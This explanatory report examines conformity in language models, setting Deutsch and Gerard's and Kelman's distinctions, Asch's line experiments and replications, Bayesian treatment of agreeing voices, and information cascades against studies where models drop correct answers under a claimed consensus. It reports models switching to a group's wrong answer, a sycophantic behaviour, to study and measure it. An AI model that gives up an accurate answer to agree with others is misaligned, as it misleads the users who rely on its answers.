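# Informational and normative conformity in language model answers

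## Two reasons to go along with a majority

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often change an answer when the prompt reports that others gave a different one. Researchers call this conformity, a term from social psychology for a person's shift toward the judgments or behaviour of a group. It matters in practice because developers now run several models on the same task and give each model the others' answers as it works.

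In an invented example, worded like the prompts in Hu and Qu's *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a model is asked which planet in the solar system is the largest. Option B is Saturn and option C is Jupiter. On its own, the model picks C. The experimenter then adds a few lines to the prompt saying that other people have shared their answers and that Person 1 through Person 6 all chose B. When asked again, the model picks B. The six people do not exist. A *claimed consensus* is a statement in the prompt that several others gave the same answer, whether or not those people exist.

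Switches like this are common. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four fairly small models with six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer in 62.9% of cases. When three peers were right and the other three were split among different wrong answers, the models did so in 15.6% of cases. Larger models conform too, and *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports conformity in every frontier model it covers.

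The model's move from Jupiter to Saturn has three possible explanations, all of which predict the same answer, B. The model may have treated the six people's agreement as evidence, since six people who agree about a planet are usually right. Training may have left it with a habit of going along with whoever else is in the conversation. Or the repetition of "the answer is B" six times just before the reply may have made B more likely to come next, whether or not the words were attributed to people.

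Asking a model why it went along with the majority does not settle which reason applied. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) asked models why they had followed the group in 514 cases. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260. The two models may have switched for different reasons, or they may only describe themselves differently, and it is impossible to tell which from their replies. Weng and colleagues call their benchmark a necessary but not sufficient test of conformity.

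### Evidence and approval

Psychologists studying people had this problem much earlier. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that their colleagues used "group influence" as a label for quite different things. The work they had in mind included Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors unanimously misjudged the length of a line and a lone volunteer often followed them.

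Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence. Informational influence leads a person to accept what someone else offers "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to conform with another's "positive expectations", meaning expectations that bring good feeling when met and alienation when not. The main terms in the rest of this report come from this distinction. *Informational conformity* is adopting others' answer because one takes it as evidence of what is true, and *normative conformity* is adopting it to gain approval or avoid disapproval.

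The two reasons usually occur together, as Deutsch and Gerard noted, but either can occur without the other. A person can repeat the group's opinion while disbelieving it, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with them. Deutsch and Gerard's best example involves only one person, who judges which of two lines is longer in an optical illusion and then learns that a measuring instrument they consider infallible gave the other answer. They may well change their mind, even though there is no one to please.

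Deutsch and Gerard also proposed conditions under which the two influences should differ. They argued that people who are unsure of their own judgment should be more open to both. If they are right, more conformity on hard questions is little evidence of which influence caused it. Doubt about the *others'* judgment is more useful because it should weaken informational influence in particular, though they acknowledged having no data on this. Normative influence should weaken when nobody can tell who gave which answer.

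### Complying and accepting

A second distinction from the same decade is between changing what one says and changing what one believes. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman drew it from a study of seventh-grade pupils, which he looked back on half a century later in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). The pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays on the subject. Some were strongly encouraged to support the speaker, with an attractive and certain reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom. The first group conformed more in their essays, but later questionnaires showed that the freer group's attitudes had changed more. Kelman concluded that *public conformity* and *private acceptance* are separate processes with separate causes.

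Kelman soon found the pair too simple. Religious converts, victims of "brainwashing" and some patients in psychotherapy did change their beliefs, but the new beliefs depended on outside support. So he settled on three processes. In *compliance*, a person goes along to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In *identification*, they go along to maintain a relationship that is part of who they are. In *internalization*, the new view fits the person's own values and doesn't depend on outside support.

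*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) reports an experiment in which Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the recording, the speaker seemed to have power over resources, to be attractive, to be credible, or to be none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. They expressed the powerful speaker's opinions only when he would see their answers. They expressed the attractive speaker's opinions as long as they were thinking of him, and the credible speaker's opinions whether or not he was on their minds or would see their answers.

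Informational influence does not always produce acceptance, and normative influence does not always produce compliance. Textbooks tend to pair them this way, and OpenTextBC's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* describes private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. But Deutsch and Gerard sorted influence by its reason, while Kelman's original pair sorts it by whether it lasts in private. With identification, a person may sincerely hold a view, even in private, for the sake of belonging. And someone who sincerely follows a majority purely as evidence may drop its answer later, on learning that everyone had copied from the same neighbour.

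The gap between the schemes is wider for models. A model's *private answer* is the one it gives in a separate call that, as far as it can tell, the others will not see. If the private answer still agrees with the majority, the model could have accepted the others' answers as evidence, but a trained habit of agreeing could produce the same result without an audience. A return to the model's first answer is also hard to interpret. A model normally carries nothing from one call to the next except text that someone passes along, so if the private call leaves out what the others said, the model will tend to return to its first answer simply because it has the original prompt again. That return is not evidence that the model had been "only complying".

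### What the terms can mean for a language model

Nobody has established that a language model wants to be liked, but this hardly matters for informational conformity, which requires only that the answer move with the evidence. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and six sources that agree can shift those probabilities a lot if they are good sources, but only a little if they are poor.

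Normative conformity is harder to apply to language models, but the most likely place to find an equivalent is in how developers train them. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer, a step called instruction tuning, which produces an *instruction-tuned model*. If people tend to prefer agreeable answers, the model could learn to agree out of habit. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*, and normative conformity would be a similar tendency directed at a group. Models could also pick up conformity by imitation, since human writing is full of people who give way in meetings, and a model that continues the record of a meeting may reproduce that behavior.

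Neither route requires a feeling or a wish, so the definitions for models should not mention one and can instead refer to what changes the answer. Conformity in a model is informational to the extent that it varies with the others' reliability, which depends on how often they are right, what information they had, and whether they worked separately. It is normative to the extent that it comes from a learned tendency to agree regardless of how informative the others are. The clearest sign of that tendency is an answer that changes with the social consequences of disagreeing while the others' reliability stays the same. A model can show both kinds of conformity, to different degrees, on a single question.

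*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which the model takes part in a meeting of twenty that must choose a banana or an apple to display in a room. The prompt gives the model a private preference for the apple and says that two other participants favour the banana. In one version the ballot is named and everyone will see the vote; in another it is anonymous. Naming the ballot gives the model no new information about which fruit to choose. In a separate comparison the ballot stays anonymous, but the others have been to the room and know its wall colour and lighting, so their opinion is better informed. Bito and colleagues describe the two kinds of conformity in terms of motives, as one would for people. The votes show only which added sentence changed them, which is all the functional definition requires.

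Papers do not all use these terms in the same way. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* calls a setting "informational" when the group's answer is a word the model itself tends to prefer, and "normative" when it is not. Conformity was higher in the informational setting. This result concerns how plausible the answer already was to the model, rather than the group's reliability or the negative consequences of disagreeing with it.

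Repeated text may also cause a model to switch its answer. A prompt that reports six people's answers also contains the same answer six times, and when Hu and Qu deleted the people and kept the sentences, most of the switching remained. Because this kind of conformity does not require other people, it might not depend on how reliable they are or on the consequences of disagreeing with them. It is harder to say whether a bare, repeated assertion can itself work as a kind of evidence, though Hu and Qu are inclined to think it does.

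### How the experiments run

Most of the studies use the same procedure. Researchers first ask the model a question on its own and record its *initial answer*. They then give it a prompt with the same question and a claimed consensus, usually for a wrong option, and record the second answer. Many studies also set the model to choose its most probable output every time. In principle, the same prompt then always produces the same reply, so any change must come from the added text.

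The usual summary is the *conformity rate*, the share of cases in which the model gives the majority's answer instead of its own initial answer or, in designs like the fruit vote, its assigned preference. For questions that the model first got right:

conformity rate = (initially correct answers that switch to the majority's wrong answer) ÷ (all initially correct answers)

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested this on 23 instruction-tuned models. They told each model that four other AI assistants had answered the question and all agreed. The average conformity rate was 22.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. It was 71.0% on SimpleQA, where a model must recall an obscure fact without any answer options. Rates varied widely between models, from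 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU.

Small differences in method make rates hard to compare across papers. Weng and colleagues count every correct answer that becomes wrong, even if the model switches to an option nobody suggested. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses seven earlier participants instead of four or six, and allows the model to reply only with a single letter. Qu and colleagues leave the model's first answer in the conversation, so a model that switches visibly contradicts itself, while Hussain and Nielbo's prompt leaves that answer out. Models also change some answers without a majority to follow. When Hu and Qu only asked their models to double-check, 10.3% of the correct answers changed.

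### Why the cause matters

Suppose seven models review a contract, and six of them have read the same faulty summary. The seventh has read the contract itself and got it right, but it sees six votes against its answer. If its conformity is informational, it should help to add a line to the prompt saying that the six all relied on one summary. Their agreement is then worth roughly one vote, and the seventh model should keep its answer more often. If the model instead has a learned tendency to agree, that line doesn't address the cause, and the model should still switch to the majority's answer almost as often. The developers would have to change the training or hide the votes until the seventh model has answered. If the model switches because the same text is repeated, describing the sources better may help less than cutting the six statements down to one.

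Going along with a majority is often correct, so a general instruction to stand firm is a poor substitute for knowing which of the two reasons is at work. Hussain and Nielbo tested this by also showing models a unanimous group that was right about questions the models had got wrong. Telling the models to reconsider each question on its own merits raised the share of correct MMLU answers they kept against a wrong group by 7.9 percentage points, but it cut the share of wrong answers they corrected after hearing from a right group by 15.3 points. The right and wrong groups used the same wording, and nothing in the prompt indicated which assistants deserved more trust.

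## Asch's experiment, its replications and the dispute over what it shows

Most conformity experiments on language models descend from a series that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran on American college students and published between 1951 and 1956. Textbooks cite the series as proof that people give way to groups, and often that they do it to fit in. The evidence that people give way is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence about their reasons, which are what matter for interpreting a model's switch from Jupiter to Saturn.

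*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes earlier experiments on claimed consensus, in which psychologists told students what experts or large groups thought about a matter of taste or opinion, then recorded how far the students' views moved. The groups were often fictitious. Asch wondered whether the students had changed their minds at all, or had only given the answers they thought good subjects should give. In his own experiment, the group was in the room and the subjects could see the facts for themselves.

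### The line task

Seven to nine young men sat in two rows in a classroom. The experimenter put up one card with a single vertical line and another with three lines, and each man in turn called out which of the three matched the single one. All but one of the men were *confederates*, students who had rehearsed their answers. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. On six of the 18 rounds, the confederates answered correctly. On the other twelve, the *critical trials*, they all named the same wrong line, which was off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. They had been told not to argue with the participant, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers.

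The fullest report, Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), covers 123 white men aged 17 to 25 from three colleges. They answered wrongly on 36.8% of the critical trials. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their judgments without knowing anyone else's, answered wrongly on 0.7%.

Participants varied widely in how often they conformed. Of the 123 men, 29 (24%) never gave a wrong answer on a critical trial, while six gave wrong answers on all twelve, so 117 resisted the group at least once. The mean was 4.4 errors and the median was 3. Overall, 63.2% of answers were correct despite a unanimous group. *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951), the first published version of the experiment, gave similar figures, with 68% of answers correct and 26% of participants never swayed.

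Asch's 36.8% is also not quite a conformity rate in the sense used for models, because he counted every error, including those in which the participant picked a line between the correct one and the group's choice. In those cases the group influenced the participant, but he did not adopt its answer. When the confederates chose the worst of the three lines, 19% of the errors were compromises of this kind.

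### What raised and lowered the error rate

Asch varied the number of confederates from one to fifteen. Participants erred on 3.6% of critical trials when one confederate opposed them, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. No larger group raised the error rate above 37.1%. Confederates beyond the third added little, either because three people are enough to make disagreement uncomfortable or because participants didn't regard each additional answer as an independent judgment.

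Participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave correct answers. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one confederate broke from the group by choosing a line even less accurate than the group's. This result fits both normative and informational conformity. The dissenter did not support the right answer, but he may have made disagreement less lonely. He also showed that somebody in the room could misjudge the lines, which gave participants a reason to trust the others' eyesight less.

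Asch also had the ally join the majority halfway through, and errors jumped to about the level of participants who had never had an ally. When the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. The participant was then alone against the majority but still knew that someone else had seen the lines the same way.

The variation with written answers bears most directly on approval. Fourteen participants arrived "late" and were allowed to write their judgments down while the confederates called theirs out. Errors fell to 12.5%, and nobody followed the group to the worst line. This drop is not enough evidence to attribute about two thirds of the original effect to having to speak in public and the rest to real doubt. Asch thought the sample was too small to establish the difference statistically. All but one of the fourteen also assumed that the experimenter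 would compare their written answers with the group's, so they still had an audience, though a smaller one.

Other variations suggest both informational and normative conformity. In one, 18 participants judged whether a line was longer or shorter than a standard, and errors fell from 56.7% when the difference was a quarter of an inch to 25.7% when it was three quarters. Informational conformity predicts this drop, since people should rely less on others' judgments when they can see the answer more clearly themselves. But a few participants yielded even when the lines differed by seven inches.

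Asch varied how often the confederates were right, and participants seem to have followed them less when they were right more often. Participants erred on 53% of critical trials when the confederates were right on 2 of 14 rounds, compared with 26% when they were right on 26 of 32. If participants had been learning how reliable the group was, they should have followed it more when its record was better. However, the differences weren't statistically significant, and Asch suggested that rounds of agreement may also have eased some of the strain of dissenting.

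At one of the three colleges, participants often knew the confederates and would have to face them afterwards, yet they didn't conform more. They made errors on 33.4% of critical trials, against 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two. These differences weren't significant either, and that college prided itself on teaching independence, which may have cancelled out any extra pressure to conform.

### What the participants said

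Asch interviewed each man immediately after the session. Of the 54 who answered a question about whether the others had made them doubt their accuracy, 70% said they had. Of the 47 he asked about their eyesight, 40% said they had doubted their vision. One said, "Maybe my eyes were going bad," and another thought his glasses might be at fault. Many of those who had resisted the group had doubts too. A few of them became convinced that the majority was right but went on reporting what they saw because they thought the experiment required it.

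The participants who yielded the most did so for different reasons. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, although the lines looked the same to them as before. Others knew the group was wrong but went along to avoid seeming odd or defective. A very few seemed unaware that they had yielded. Asch illustrated these types with selected cases and did not estimate how much of the 36.8% each type accounted for.

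One man who erred eight times told the interviewer: "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." That is almost purely informational conformity. But he also said that he didn't want to be the only one disagreeing, and that he was afraid of spoiling the experimenter's statistics. The last reason concerns what he thought the experimenter wanted, rather than the truth about the lines or the group's opinion of him. When a researcher gives a model a prompt full of other people's answers, its response may likewise reflect what the researcher seems to want.

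Several participants suspected that the others were copying the first man to speak. If so, eight matching answers were little better as evidence than one. Some participants drew that conclusion and kept to their own answers. Others had the same suspicion but still went along with the group, which is difficult to explain if they were treating the answers only as evidence. Asch added, however, that most such suspicions were fleeting.

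The interviews may overstate doubt, because participants tended to play down their conformity. Men who had followed the group ten or twelve times often said that they had done so once or twice. Nearly everyone, whether or not they had yielded, said that independence was the better course, so those who had yielded had some reason to describe themselves as honestly confused instead of eager to fit in. Even so, the interviews show that the lines being easy to tell apart does not mean everyone who gave a wrong answer knew it was wrong.

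### Does the effect recur?

The best-known failure to replicate came from Britain. In *The Asch Effect: A Child of Its Time?* (1980), Perrin and Spencer tested students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry and got one conforming answer in 396 critical trials. They proposed that Asch's results reflected something about America in the early 1950s. In later work, they used young men on probation as participants and probation officers as confederates, and found about as much conformity as Asch had. The students may have trusted their own judgment more, and the young men on probation certainly had more to lose by disagreeing, so informational influence, normative influence or both could explain the difference.

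*Asch Fails Again* (Lalancette and Standing, 1990) used a more ambiguous stimulus than Asch's unequal lines. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) describes the results as mixed. This is awkward for the informational account, under which greater ambiguity should make people rely more on others, and for the view that the conformity effect is constant.

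*Culture and Conformity* (1996), Bond and Smith's meta-analysis of 133 studies from 17 countries, found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people place more weight on the group, than in individualist ones. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that the average error rate was 25% in the 44 studies that followed Asch's procedure strictly. Asch's own figure was higher, at 36.8%.

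In all such studies, the confederates may act unconvincingly. Mori and Arai (2010) avoided using confederates by giving participants polarizing sunglasses that made one person in each group see different lines from the others on the same screen. The majority could therefore disagree with that person while answering honestly. The 16 women in the minority position conformed about as much as Asch's participants had, while the 10 men did not conform. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance, but the women's result shows that the effect doesn't depend on bad acting.

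Most later studies have found the effect. Takano and Sogon (2008) reported a 25% error rate among 40 male students in Japan, and Ušto and colleagues (2019) reported 35.4% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that 59% of the Bosnian participants conformed at least once, compared with three quarters of Asch's sample. The Bosnian participants conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

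Franzen and Mader ran the largest of these recent experiments at the University of Bern in 2021. They recruited 210 students, seated each one with five confederates for ten rounds of the line task, and analysed data from 202 of them. On the six critical trials, participants who were not paid for accuracy were wrong 33% of the time. Franzen and Mader call this a perfect replication, which slightly overstates the match. Most of their comparisons were harder than Asch's, and errors ranged from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another. No participants judged the lines alone, so some of the mistakes on the harder trials might have happened without a group.

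They then asked the same students five political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. On that question, 72% of participants said yes when the confederates said yes, and 29% said yes when the confederates said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. It combines the shifts produced by groups pushing in opposite directions, whereas the figure for lines counts errors in one direction. The two figures therefore measure different things, though Franzen and Mader find them strikingly close. The political result does show that the groups moved opinions on matters that have no answer to look up.

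FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the Bosnian and Swiss studies and marks both as successful. The list is incomplete, since it omits Perrin and Spencer. No multi-site or preregistered replication appears to have come out since 2023, so the evidence that the effect recurs comes from many separate laboratories, most of them testing students, rather than from one large coordinated test. Together, these studies are still strong evidence that the effect recurs, though they give only weak support for any particular percentage.

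### What the errors mean

People who accept Asch's finding still disagree about what it shows. The Simply Psychology study guide *Asch Conformity Experiment* says that most of the yielding was normative and that participants privately knew the majority was wrong. *The Asch-Conformity Experiment*, a project description from an Austrian university, calls the same experiment strong evidence of informational influence. Neither label fits all of the men Asch interviewed, since some believed the group and others didn't.

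In *A Puzzling Misinterpretation of the Asch "Conformity" Study* (1990), Friend, Rafferty and Bramel surveyed American social psychology textbooks and argued that textbook writers had turned a study of independence and conformity into a study of conformity alone. Asch had stressed that most answers were correct and that the lines had more influence than the group did. Of the 20 textbooks Richard Griggs surveyed in 2015, only one reported that most answers had gone against the majority. Textbooks may emphasize conformity partly because students who deny what they see in about a third of their answers make a better story and a memorable warning. Jetten and Hornsey point out in *The line between conformity and resistance* (2014) that Western cultures tend to treat standing firm as courage and going along as weakness.

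In *A Nonconformist Account of the Asch Experiments* (2006), Hodges and Geyer argued that participants were trying to balance truth, trust and solidarity. Participants owe the experimenter an honest report, but they also have reason to trust eight apparently sincere people and to show that they aren't dismissing them. Someone who dissents most of the time and agrees now and then may be respecting all three values. On this account, an occasional wrong answer is a reasonable way to handle conflicting demands and need not be submission to the group.

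The account fits one feature of Asch's data very well, since 88 of the 123 participants mixed right and wrong answers. But some people may have mixed their answers simply because they yielded where they were least sure. Error rates ranged from 17.1% on one critical trial to 54.5% on another. Participants were also more consistent than an attempt to balance right and wrong answers would suggest. In a version with 36 critical trials, nobody who stayed independent for the first eight yielded later.

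Personality tests provide some evidence against the purely normative reading. If people conform to win approval, those who want approval most should conform most. Franzen and Mader measured the need for approval with a questionnaire and found no relation to conformity in the whole sample, and only a small one among women. Earlier work had found a positive relation, in one case with 64 female students judging sounds, so their result counts only slightly against the normative reading.

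Asch passed on an idea for a cleaner test from his colleague Dorothy Dinnerstein. The experimenter would ask how long the lines *look* instead of which lines are equal. Other people's answers are evidence of a line's length, but hardly of how it looks to someone else. A participant who still gave the group's answer would therefore have a reason other than treating it as evidence.

### Paying people to be right

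A stronger way to separate the two causes is to change how much accuracy matters. Asch tried a mild version of this by telling 11 participants that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show them which answers had been wrong. They still erred on 36.7% of critical trials. Asch pointed out that expecting a check does nothing to settle a person's doubts in the meantime.

In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (1996), Baron, Vandello and Brunsman varied the reward for accuracy and the difficulty of the task. Their 90 participants took what looked like an eyewitness test, picking a man out of a line-up or describing figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants were given an easy version and others a hard one. Half were told nothing about a reward, and half could win $20 if their accuracy put them in the top 12%.

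According to Franzen and Mader's summary of the results, conformity on the easy version without a reward was close to Asch's figure of about a third. Rewarding correct answers cut it by about half, to 15%. On the hard version, the reward increased conformity.

A simple calculation shows why the direction changes. Let V be what a correct answer is worth to the participant, p the chance that their own answer is right, q the chance that the group's answer is right, and S the social cost of disagreeing. Following the group is the better choice when

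qV > pV − S, which is the same as S > (p − q)V.

On an easy question, p is well above q, so the right-hand side is positive and grows with V. As the reward for a correct answer rises, the discomfort of disagreeing is less often enough to make the participant conform. On a hard question, the participant may reasonably think that two people who agree are more likely to be right than someone answering alone. Then q is above p and the right-hand side is negative, so following the group makes sense even if disagreeing causes no discomfort, and a larger reward makes following the group more attractive.

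The rise on hard questions is more informative than the fall on easy ones, because someone who conforms only for approval has no reason to conform more when accuracy is rewarded. The fall on easy questions does suggest that people had been giving up accuracy for comfort, but the reward may instead have raised p by making them look more carefully. The experiment was also small for its design, with about 22 people in each of the four combinations of difficulty and reward.

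In later studies, the effect of payment seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. Franzen and Mader paid half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct line, and errors fell from 33% to 25%. Fujita and Mori (2017) found that conformity disappeared when they rewarded individuals for accuracy in the line task, though only 10 people were in that condition. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) asked 391 people online to answer 60 trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each, and found that payments of up to $3 increased agreement with it. Lines are easy to judge and trivia is often hard, so Baron and colleagues' result predicts these findings. The fall on the line task is what one would expect if the studies in which payment raised conformity were right, though Franzen and Mader think it casts doubt on them.

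### What this means for testing models

The usual conformity experiment on a language model is closer to a variation Asch proposed in 1956 than to his original experiment. In that variation, the experimenter would only tell the participant how a group had judged the lines, to study the effect of knowing that others disagree without their being present. Asch thought the two setups were different enough to need comparing. A high conformity rate under a claimed consensus therefore does not replicate his result, even if it is close to 36.8%.

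It is easy to repeat the textbooks' mistake with models by reporting only how often they conform. Hussain and Nielbo found an average conformity rate of 22.8% on MMLU, which means that the models kept 77.2% of their initially correct answers, and a reader needs both figures. The spread matters as much as it did for Asch's students, because the same average can come from a model that conforms occasionally on every topic or from one that always conforms on a few topics and never on the rest, and a developer would want to know which.

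Perrin and Spencer's study of engineers shows why a conformity rate found in one sample may not hold in another. For language models, model family and release date are the counterparts of country and generation. Asking one model a thousand questions is like putting one student through a thousand trials, which gives a precise estimate for that student but almost no idea of what the next one will do. If conformity among American students could change within a few decades, there is little reason to expect a rate measured on one release to hold for its successor, which may have been trained quite differently.

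If a model answers an easy question correctly on its own but switches when others disagree, that also doesn't show that it switched because of pressure to agree. Asch's control group was right more than 99% of the time, yet two in five of the participants he asked had come to doubt what they saw because of the group. A model that answers Jupiter when nobody disagrees may likewise have given real weight to six people who say Saturn.

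Baron and colleagues' design could be adapted fairly directly to language models. A researcher could ask easy and hard questions, and tell the model in half of the prompts that accuracy is especially important on that question. This instruction must not say whom to trust, or nudge the model toward its own judgment as Hussain and Nielbo's instruction did. If it lowered conformity on easy questions and raised it on hard ones, that would be good evidence that the model was using the others' answers as information. If it lowered conformity on both, the model might only have learned to keep its own answer when a prompt mentions accuracy.

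## When other people's agreement is evidence

Probability theory shows how much other people's agreement justifies changing an answer, so it is a natural benchmark for informational conformity. Economists have used it to look for conformity that evidence cannot explain, first in people and more recently in language models. But both people and models also deviate from this benchmark for reasons unrelated to pressure to agree.

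### What six voices are worth

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model working alone gives A a probability of 80%. The *odds* of B are its probability divided by A's, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Then one other person answers B. If this person is right with probability q, they answer B with probability q when B is correct and with probability 1 − q when A is correct. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each such answer multiplies the odds by this ratio. For k people who all answer B:

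odds of B afterwards = odds of B beforehand × [q ÷ (1 − q)]^k

The formula assumes *independent errors*, meaning mistakes that do not come from a shared source, so that each added agreeing voice adds evidence.

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is A rather than B, so the odds of B are 0.25, and six people who are each right 60% of the time independently choose B. Each person multiplies the odds of B by 1.5, and together they multiply them by about 11.4, to 2.85. That is a probability of 74%, so the model should switch to B, even though none of the six is right 80% of the time. Three such people would raise the probability of B to 46%, and a fourth would raise it to 56%.

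If all six instead copied their answer from one website that is right 60% of the time, the odds of B rise by a factor of 1.5 only once. B reaches only 27%, so the model should keep A. The six statements in the prompt could be identical in both cases.

| Accuracy of each voice | Probability of B after six independent voices | Probability of B after six copies of one voice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 14% |
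| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 74% | 27% |
| 70% | 98% | 37% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 69% |

Most prompts that claim a consensus leave out how accurate the other people are and where their answers came from, so the right response depends on what the model assumes about both. By the formula, even a model that is 99.9% sure the largest planet is Jupiter, with Saturn as the only other option, should switch if six independent people say Saturn and each is right 76% of the time. But six such answers are probably not independent. Hardly anyone gets this question wrong, so a joke or a misprinted answer key is a likelier explanation than six separate mistakes.

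The number of options matters too, as Kawada and Kellis (2026) show in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. If there are four options and a person's wrong answers fall evenly on the other three, the ratio becomes 3q ÷ (1 − q), and an answer from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 1.5. But if most wrong answers fall on one tempting option, a person choosing that option is much weaker evidence for it.

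### When the voices share a source

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst examined the firm's audited accounts, another used its payment data from the banks, and the third interviewed its suppliers. In the second, all three drew different, detailed arguments from the same credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method that uses only the analysts' reports can reliably tell such groups apart. Reports that are worded differently may still rest on the same evidence, and analysts who worked separately may write nearly the same thing.

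Many real groups fall between these two. In the simplest statistical model, where errors follow a bell curve and any two of them have correlation ρ, k voices carry as much evidence as k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, six voices count as 2.4. Using this as an approximation in the two-option example puts B at about 40%, and the switch stops being justified once the correlation passes roughly 0.15.

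Language models often make the same errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had several copies of one model judge what a teammate believed, then compared how often all the copies were wrong at once with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to only 1.11. Earlier work cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models also make correlated errors, and that more capable models do so more. A model that sees the same answer from six AI assistants should usually count them as far fewer than six independent sources.

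Some models can discount overlapping reports almost perfectly when they are given the numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and reports from the same source ranged from fully independent to identical. The prompts explained how the reports arose, so each case had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of that answer in all but two of 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical reports from one source as 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability.

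Results are more uneven when the information about sources comes in ordinary prose. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) varied whether reports in a dispute rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol still used information about the sources, since its choices reversed completely when the researchers exchanged two sources' track records. It may have given those records so much weight that independence made little difference. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two smaller models did not account for a note that several news reports were reprints of one story, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

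### Information cascades

Answers can also lose their independence because people see each other's choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modeled this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). People in the model decide one after another. Each person has a private clue and sees what earlier people chose, but not their clues.

Suppose each clue is right two thirds of the time, so it multiplies the odds of the option it favors by 2. The first person follows her clue. If the second person's clue points the other way, the two clues cancel out, and we assume he follows his own. The first two choices therefore reveal two clues. If both people chose B and the third person's clue points to A, the odds of B are 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 2, so she should still choose B. Since she would have chosen B with either clue, her choice adds no information. The fourth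 person and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third, which is called an *information cascade*. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) gives the general rule that people use their own clue until one option leads by two choices, and then ignore it.

A hundred people in such a line provide only as much evidence as two clues. The line also settles on the wrong answer one time in five, even though everyone in it is rational and nobody is trying to fit in. The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, and if they disagree, the process starts again with the next two.

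Anderson and Holt tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), where students took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from, and cascades often formed. But people in such experiments generally follow others too little. In 2010, the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 of these experiments, covering 2,813 participants and 29,923 decisions. He reports, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*, that the average participant went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. Someone trying to be right as often as possible would do so whenever the odds were above 1 to 1. Asch's participants, by contrast, often gave up a judgment they could check with their own eyes, so a general tendency to conform cannot easily explain both results.

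Language models may follow one another more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapted an experiment on song downloads in which later users could see earlier users' choices. On its measure of herding, the models scored about nine times as high as people when social influence was weak and four times as high when it was strong. Models trained to reason before answering herded less than the others. The models had no private clues and the songs had no correct ranking, so the result does not show how much herding the evidence would have justified.

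### A majority with no information

In an ordinary cascade, both a rational person and a conformist would follow the majority, so doing so reveals little about the reason. Goeree and Yariv (2015), in *Conformity in the lab*, removed the rational reason. Before guessing, each participant chose between a useful private clue and a list of earlier participants' guesses. The list included only people who had turned down a private clue. The first of them had guessed without any information, and the rest had seen only such guesses, so the likelihood ratio of the whole list was exactly 1. Anyone who only wanted to be right should have taken the clue.

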